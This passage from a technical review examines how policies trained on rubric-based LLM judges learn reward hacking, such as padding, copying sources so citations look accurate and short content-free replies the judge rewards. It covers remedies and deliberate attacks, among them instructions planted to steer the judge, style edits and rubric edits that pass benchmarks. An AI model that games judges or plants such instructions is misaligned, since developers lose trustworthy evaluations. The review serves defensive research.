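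Such criteria are easy to add, but they cover only tricks that someone has noticed. For example, a rule against self-praise does not prevent false claims in a long list.

### Drawing criteria from current answers

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) look for new faults and strengths as training proceeds. For each prompt, a language model compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control, which is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step. The language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria and removes duplicates. About eight new criteria then join the human-written ones before the policy is updated. One example is that the answer should avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", a criterion that the medical rubrics lacked.

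The mathematical argument assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric omits. The error in the direction of a training update is then at most

√(average of ‖∇ log π‖²) × (sum of the absolute weights of the missing criteria)

where ∇ log π measures how the probability of an answer changes with the policy's parameters. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers this limit. The argument doesn't cover adding a wrong one, and the paper's own example shows how that could happen. It praises an answer for saying that only carbon dioxide turns limewater milky, but sulphur dioxide does so too. A criterion drawn from that answer would reward a false claim.

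The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers without a rubric. AlpacaEval also gives a win rate adjusted for length.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Human-written rubrics plus a fixed set of general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
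| New criteria, compared with the untrained model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| New criteria, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Human-written rubrics raised the win rate by 16.4 points, but adjusting for length removed the entire gain. This is some of the clearest evidence that training on a fixed rubric can teach a policy to write longer answers and little else. The new criteria raised the adjusted win rate by 2.2 to 3.3 points over the untrained model. The fixed general criteria also produced most of that improvement, and writing them takes no extra model calls.

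Rezaei and colleagues also tested a policy trained on expert science questions. On GPQA-Diamond, where the right answers are known, it scored 36.2% with human-written rubrics and up to 38.1% with new criteria. The benchmark has 198 questions, so the difference is about four questions.

### Replacing criteria as the policy changes

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write research reports. Before training, a language model read search results and wrote permanent criteria for each question. At every training step, GPT-4.1 read all the current answers to the question and added positive criteria that rewarded strengths or newly found information, and negative criteria that penalised faults such as copying passages word for word to make the citations look accurate.

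To limit the cost, the method scores every current answer on the added criteria, drops any criterion on which all the answers score the same, and keeps those with the largest standard deviation. This can remove penalties that are still needed. Once every answer avoids copying, the method drops the criterion against it, so copying can return until GPT-4.1 detects it again.

Without the evolving criteria, the average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap grew during training. All three benchmarks use rubrics, so this result doesn't show whether readers would notice the improvement. The average score on short questions with known answers also rose, from 58.0% before reinforcement learning to 61.3% for the full model after it, but Shao and colleagues did not test how much of that gain came from the evolving criteria.

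Searching for information before writing the permanent criteria also helped. In a shorter experiment, training on criteria written without a search lowered scores on three of four benchmarks. With criteria written after a search, only one of the four scores fell by more than a tenth of a point.

*MetaRubric*, from October 2026, also revises criteria in response to the policy's errors, while preserving what the original rubric was meant to require. It tests revisions on both the original cases and altered ones. Its reported rubric scores come from a panel of three stronger models, so they have the same limitation as the results for evolving criteria.

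### Leaving criteria out at random

Rubric dropout makes the reward for any one criterion unreliable. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 8 points. The first owes its lead to one criterion, while the second gained a point on each of eight. If each criterion has an independent probability f of removal, both leads shrink to 8(1 − f) on average, but the variance of a lead is

f(1 − f) × (sum of the squared points gained on each criterion)

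At f = 0.5, both leads average 4 points, but the standard deviation is 4 for the first answer, whose lead is either 0 or 8, and 1.4 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion, but they present this as an intuition, not an established cause.

The measured benefit of dropout is also uncertain. In science, dropout raised the scores Claude gave late in training by 2.1 to 7.0 points, across all three model sizes and both settings. In medicine, the largest gain was 3.0 points, when the 4-billion-parameter policy scored 26.2% with half the criteria removed and 23.2% without dropout. A second run with the same dropout settings scored 23.1%. Removing 60% of the criteria lowered the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's score by half a point.

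A more basic limit is that dropout cannot supply criteria the rubric leaves out. It may stop a policy from relying on a few easy items, but if no criterion penalises false claims, no random selection of those criteria will either. For this reason, *RubricArmor* (2026) presents repairs made before training as a complement to dropout.

### Tests that did not use another rubric

A fix that raises the score on one rubric may only have moved the problem to a different list of criteria, so the most useful tests judge the answers in another way.

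| Remedy | Effect on rubric scores | Evidence without a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, penalties for known tricks | Not measured separately | Examples of answers only |
| Rezaei and colleagues, criteria from current answers | Up to 2.3 points over human-written rubrics | Whole-answer comparisons by models; questions with known answers |
| Shao and colleagues, evolving criteria | Up to 2 points | None for the evolving criteria alone |
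| Yang and colleagues, rubric dropout | Up to 7.0 points | None |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouped criteria with failure clauses | 10.8 points on the physicians' criteria | Whole-answer comparisons by models; questions with known answers |

When both policies were limited to 2,048 tokens, a judge without a rubric preferred the policy trained with ProRubric's grouped criteria over the one trained with the ordinary sum in 83% of decided medical pairs and 79% of science pairs. Judges disagreed on whether ProRubric's medical answers were better than the untrained model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33.1% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80.2%.

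None of these five studies reports a blind comparison of the trained answers by people. Among the remedies for rubric training, GEAR, which discounts credit when its conditions fail, is an exception, as human reviewers preferred its answers to those of the ordinary sum. A check with 200 blind comparisons would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, small enough to detect a preference as strong as the 78.4% that Mahmoud and colleagues' judges showed for the untrained model.

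## Deliberate attacks through the answer and through the rubric

Training a policy against a judge exposes the judge's weaknesses even when nobody intends it. A person can also search for these weaknesses deliberately, and can sometimes change the rubric too.

### Who could attack

| Attacker | Can change | Can usually see | Stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student in an automatically graded exam | Their own answers | The questions, sometimes the rubric | A better mark |
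| Developer entering a leaderboard | All of a model's answers | The questions, the scores and often which judge gives them | A higher rank |
| Supplier of training data | The answers that the judge compares | Samples of the judge's verdicts | A model that favours certain answers |
| Person who edits the rubric | Wording and weights | Benchmark results and samples of real use | Scores or labels that favour certain answers |
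| Person who picks the validation examples | The test that a new rubric must pass | The rubric and the test | Approval for a rubric that should fail |

A false verdict misplaces one entry in an exam or on a leaderboard, but it does more harm as a training label because it influences how the model answers other questions.

The information an attacker can see matters as much as what they can change. A student submits once and never learns which attempt would have worked. The simulated attacker in *RubricArmor* receives the judge's feedback and can revise its answer, so it is closer to a developer who can submit to a leaderboard many times.

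### Instructions addressed to the judge

A judge reads the answer in the same prompt as its instructions, so an answer can include a sentence telling the judge what mark to give. Two studies tested this attack on judges that had rubrics.

*RubricReviewer* (2026) describes a system that reviews research papers against a list of criteria. When the researchers planted the same instruction in every test paper, the share of positive verdicts rose by 1.4 percentage points and the average rating by 0.02. With other review systems, the share rose by 2.1 to 6.1 points and the rating by 0.10 to 1.03. The researchers attribute the smaller effect to the rubric, because each verdict concerns a narrow point and has to rest on something in the paper under review. This is plausible, but the test compared whole systems that also differ in other ways. The planted instruction also asked only for a good review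 overall, whereas an attacker who knew the criteria could write a separate instruction for each one.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) replaced students' answers with fixed strings that gave the grader instructions, imitated the format of a score, or had no content. The grader rejected more than 90% of each kind. A failure rate just under 10% could still give someone who had done no work credit for up to two questions on a 20-question exam. A real cheat would also be more likely to add an instruction to a plausible wrong answer than to submit the instruction alone, and the combination may be harder to catch.

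Judges without rubrics did worse. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) planted four kinds of instruction in answers scored by five judges, including o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The instructions raised scores by an average of 0.65 to 1.29 points, mostly on a scale from 1 to 9. But a separate language model that screened the answers detected every planted instruction, so screening is a sensible precaution wherever strangers submit answers.

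### Answers with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a simpler weakness, which is that judges can accept replies with no content. During one of their training runs, the model being trained began to give answers of fewer than 30 tokens, made up of generic opening words, and the judge kept rewarding them. They then gave ten content-free replies to a range of judges. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer and the reply, and had to say whether the reply was right. The table shows how often judges accepted these replies on a set of questions from many subjects.

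| Judge | Average over ten replies | Most successful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of such attacks, attributes this to judges solving the question themselves instead of assessing the reply, and reports that larger models are more prone to it. The two Qwen judges fit that pattern, but o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 show that a capable judge need not have the problem. The explanation also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that removing the question from the prompt made judges much harder to fool, presumably because they could then only compare the reply with the correct answer. Majority voting and step-by-step reasoning were unreliable defences and sometimes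 made judges easier to fool.

Retraining the judge worked best. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 graded answers, added 20,000 answer openings labelled as wrong, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. On the general questions, it accepted none of the ten replies. Its verdicts agreed closely with people's on 500 ordinary answers (a kappa of 0.90), so it had not simply become too strict. On a second set of questions, it accepted a blank reply 0.1% of the time, compared with 11.5% for a judge trained without the added openings. A 32-billion-parameter version still accepted one of the other replies 5.1% of the time.

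These judges had a reference answer and gave a single verdict, so the figures don't carry over directly to rubrics. With an itemised rubric, one false pass earns only part of the marks. But the absolute-weight rule gives a blank answer credit for avoiding faults. In the earlier example, with weights of 5, 3 and −4, a blank answer scores 0.33. If the judge also wrongly passes each desired criterion 10% of the time, the expected score rises to 0.40, compared with 0.10 under HealthBench's rule. A developer can find both problems in minutes by scoring a blank answer and a few generic ones before the rubric goes into use.

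### Style and padding

An attacker can also leave the content alone and change how the answer reads. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, the attacker sees only the judge's scores and has 25 attempts to improve an answer by editing its style. The paper reports gains of 1 to 2 points on a 9-point scale, but these averages appear to include pairwise verdicts, which use shorter scales. The gains in ratings alone were larger:

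| Change to the answer | AlpacaEval, factual | AlpacaEval, open-ended | Arena-Hard, factual | Arena-Hard, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rewrite for clarity | 1.38 | 0.90 | 2.17 | 1.25 |
| Repeated rewrites for clarity | 1.86 | 1.09 | 3.02 | 1.66 |
| Style edits chosen at random | 2.73 | 1.81 | 3.70 | 2.18 |
| Style edits chosen from earlier scores | 2.85 | 1.85 | 3.82 | 2.27 |

About half of the gain came from a single rewrite of a kind any honest writer might make. Choosing edits cleverly added at most 0.12 points over choosing them at random, so the attack takes little skill.

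Luck may account for some of the rest. The researchers track the highest score reached in 25 rounds, and a judge whose scores vary by chance will sometimes score an answer too high. If repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of 25 would be about 1 point above average with no change to the answer. Repeated rewrites for clarity also had 25 chances at a high score, so they are the fairer comparison. The style edits raised scores by 0.6 to 1.0 points more than those rewrites did, which is still enough to reorder a close leaderboard.

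Some edits changed the meaning as well as the style. When GPT-5 rated how similar in meaning the text remained after each edit, most formatting changes scored 0.99 to 1.00 out of 1, but edits that added appeals to authority scored only 0.72.

Yang and colleagues also present automated peer review as a case study. Scores from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 5.67 to 7.63, and scores from o3-mini rose from 7.43 to 7.67. But the appendix describes the edited texts as reviews, not as the papers under review, so it is unclear whether an author could raise a paper's score this way.

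The defences worked poorly. Subtracting the estimated effect of length and headings left the scores almost unchanged. The screening model caught none of the style edits, though it had caught every planted instruction. A second model that checked the judge's explanations for signs of manipulation flagged about 80% of AlpacaEval answers, edited or not. On Arena-Hard it flagged 2.8% of the edited answers and 6.4% of the unedited ones.

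Edits that the attack tuned to one judge often failed with another. A leaderboard could therefore use an undisclosed judge for the final ranking and limit how many scores each entrant sees.

Yang and colleagues define the judge's input as a question and one or more answers, with no list of criteria. Style should matter less when a judge has to decide whether an answer gives a particular dose, but their experiments do not test this. Padding is a greater danger with rubrics, since criteria that check whether certain content is present reward it.

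*Rubricon* has its model check, when writing each criterion, whether an answer could fully satisfy it and still be wrong about the central question. If so, the model drops the criterion or caps its weight. Capping is more practical, because dropping every such criterion would leave very little. In the haemophilia case, fluids belong in the rubric, even though an answer can recommend them and never tell the user to call for help. If the side criteria are worth 30 points out of 100 in total, an answer that gets the main point wrong can't score more than 30.

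*PReMISE* (2026) adds a check after the judge has scored an answer. If the score is at least 7 out of 10, another model compares the answer with a good reference answer and assesses whether the score is deserved or results from gaming the rubric. This focuses the checking on high scores, where cheating has the most to gain, but misses an attack that raises a bad answer's score from 3 to 6.

### Edits that pass the benchmark

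Changing "within the first one or two sentences" to "clearly" in the haemophilia rubric looks like a minor wording edit. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much harm such natural-looking edits can do while the rubric still passes its usual test. The paper's rubrics are written instructions for choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two answers, without weighted criteria. The editor can change only these instructions, not the judge, the answers or the benchmark.

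Let A(R, D) be the share of pairs in dataset D on which the judge, using rubric R, agrees with the reference labels, which here are existing preference labels. An edit causes preference drift if it meets two conditions:

A(new rubric, target) < A(old rubric, target) − τ

A(new rubric, benchmark) ≥ A(old rubric, benchmark) − ε

The target is the domain where the developer will use the rubric, τ is the smallest fall that counts as drift, and ε is a small tolerance. In words, agreement falls on the target but does not fall much where the developer checks the rubric.

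The researchers built pairs of benchmarks and targets from five preference datasets. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, the judge they used to develop the edits, on 1,000 test pairs from each domain.

| Benchmark | Target | Benchmark accuracy, before and after | Target accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena, real-world questions | 0.728 → 0.732 | 0.619 → 0.524 |
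| UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena, creative writing | 0.728 → 0.721 | 0.591 → 0.545 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RMB (safety) | 0.686 → 0.706 | 0.826 → 0.547 |
| Anthropic's hh-rlhf | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.674 → 0.691 | 0.698 → 0.627 |

The third row shows the main result. The edited rubric did better on the benchmark, so a developer would probably have accepted it as an improvement, but on the target the judge using it did only slightly better than chance.

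This was by far the largest fall. The paper reports three further combinations, with falls of 3.9, 1.6 and 3.2 points. The median over all seven is 4.6 points. The 1.6-point fall came from using RMB as the benchmark and PKU-SafeRLHF as the target, the reverse of the third row. It could be due to chance. The damage an edit can do evidently depends on how much the benchmark and the target differ.

The attack also needs a well-informed editor. Ding and colleagues describe the editor's access as limited, but it includes up to 2,000 labelled pairs from each domain. An insider might have those pairs, but someone with only the benchmark would not know which way to change the rubric.

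Changing the judge would have offered little protection. The edits developed with Qwen3-14B also lowered Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on RMB from 0.822 to 0.605 and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.731 to 0.543. They transferred less strongly in other cases. On creative writing, for example, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 0.601 to 0.580.

An attack through the rubric works only if the judge follows the rubric, and some judges barely do. When *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria, the verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases with answers from Gemma and 32.2% with answers from Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty. A judge that ignores the criteria is hard to manipulate through the rubric, but for the same reason a sound rubric has little effect on its verdicts.

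### What a reviewer would see

Ding and colleagues had an independent language model compare each edited rubric with the original 30 times. It chose the edited one every time, for all four combinations in the table. They conclude that the drift comes from a shift in priorities and not from badly written rubrics.

The 120 straight wins are weaker evidence of good quality than they seem, because each set of 30 repeats the same comparison. Rubrics rewritten by other methods also won nearly every time, so the model may just favor longer or more structured text. The result is more useful as a warning about review, since a reader looking for a worse-written rubric would not have found one.

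The rubric changes in the paper's examples can seem reasonable. In one example, the question is "Do you cheat when playing games?" and the dataset's label favours an answer that explains why cheating is unfair. The edited rubric puts more weight on avoiding engagement with a risky premise, and the judge using it chose a bare denial. Both answers are safe, and some people would prefer the shorter one. Drift away from the labels therefore does not always reduce quality, but a developer who relied on those labels would want to know that the standard had changed.

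### Models trained on the altered labels

To see whether the drift carried over into training, Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 pairs from each domain, once with the original rubric and once with the edited one. They trained models on each set of labels using direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to write the other. DeepSeek-V3 then compared their answers. The table shows how often it preferred the answers of the 8-billion-parameter model trained with the edited rubric, where 50% would mean no difference.

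| Training pairs from | Tested on | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Target | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |
| Both | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |

In the paper's examples, the models trained for helpfulness gave one-word answers where a short explanation would have been better, and those trained for harmlessness refused innocent questions. DeepSeek-V3 was not a fully independent judge, because it had also rewritten the rubrics. Two separate reward models gave results in the same direction, typically preferring the affected model about 40% of the time.

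Surprisingly, the edited rubrics in the first row were slightly more accurate than the originals on both benchmarks. Ding and colleagues explain this by saying that training leads the model to write new kinds of answers, which the benchmark doesn't cover. Rubrics with similar accuracy can also produce very different labels. On the harmlessness benchmark, the original rubric is wrong on 32.6% of pairs and the edited one on 30.9%. If they are never wrong on the same pair, as many as 63.5% of the training labels could change.

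### Whether the damage is permanent

Ding and colleagues describe the drift as persistent because it appeared whichever pairs they trained on. Correcting the rubric does not change a model that has already learned from the bad labels, but they never tried to repair such a model. Chen and colleagues nevertheless cite this work for the claim that the behaviour "cannot be reversed by subsequently replacing the rubric", and warn that the damage may be permanent.

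The experiment includes something close to a repair. The comparison model started from the same point and learned from the original rubric's labels, which is what a developer would get by going back to the earlier model, relabelling the pairs and training again. That takes time and money, and it is possible only if the developer has kept the earlier model and the data. It is not yet known whether further training could correct the affected model directly.

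### Examples, votes and a second benchmark

Ding and colleagues tested three defences. They added examples of correct judgments to the judge's prompt, took a majority vote of Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3, and accepted only rubrics that also passed a second benchmark. The table shows accuracy on the target, with Qwen3-14B as the judge except in the vote.

| Target | Original rubric | Edited rubric | Four examples added | Vote of three judges | Second benchmark |
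|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 0.619 | 0.524 | 0.528 | 0.561 | 0.576 |
| Creative writing | 0.591 | 0.545 | 0.535 | 0.550 | 0.566 |
| RMB | 0.826 | 0.547 | 0.573 | 0.569 | 0.547 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.698 | 0.627 | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.650 |

Examples improved accuracy in some of the safety tests. The largest gain was Gemma's on RMB, from 0.605 to 0.678, which recovered about a third of the accuracy it had lost. On real-world questions, examples lowered Gemma's accuracy from 0.583 to 0.533. Voting recovered little accuracy because all three judges followed the same edited rubric.

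The second benchmark was the most effective defence. It roughly halved the loss on real-world questions but failed completely on RMB. The most damaging rubric passed both safety benchmarks, scoring higher than the original rubric on each. The test also favours this defence, because the researchers reselected from rubrics they had already written. An attacker who knew about the second benchmark could write new rubrics to pass it.

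### Practical controls

The most direct control is to test every new version of the rubric on labelled examples from the domain of use. The editor should not see or choose these examples, since an editor who knows the test can look for a rubric that passes it. If the old and new rubrics are tested on separate samples, about 40 labelled pairs would usually be enough to detect a fall as large as the one on RMB. Detecting the 9.5-point fall on real-world questions would take about 420 pairs, and detecting the median fall of 4.6 points would take about 1,800. Testing both rubrics on the same pairs reduces these numbers.

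The developer can use fewer labels by running the old and new rubrics on the same unlabelled answers and having a person check only the verdicts that changed. Accuracy can't fall by 27.9 points unless at least 27.9% of verdicts change, so a sample of 200 pairs would show about 56 changes or more. In a choice between two answers, each change turns a right verdict into a wrong one or the reverse. If most of the changes favour shorter answers, refusals or one company's model, the edit has moved the standard in that direction, whatever its author intended. The same comparison works on the separate verdicts of an itemised rubric.

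Someone other than the editor should review both this list and the new wording before approving each change. For the haemophilia rubric, the wording shows only that "clearly" has replaced a longer phrase, while the list would show answers that now earn 10 points with the call for help only in the last paragraph.

Version history helps developers recover when these checks fail. Each score and training label should be stored with the versions of the rubric and judge that produced it. A developer who later finds a bad edit can trace the affected labels, identify the models trained on them, and retrain those models from copies saved before the edit.
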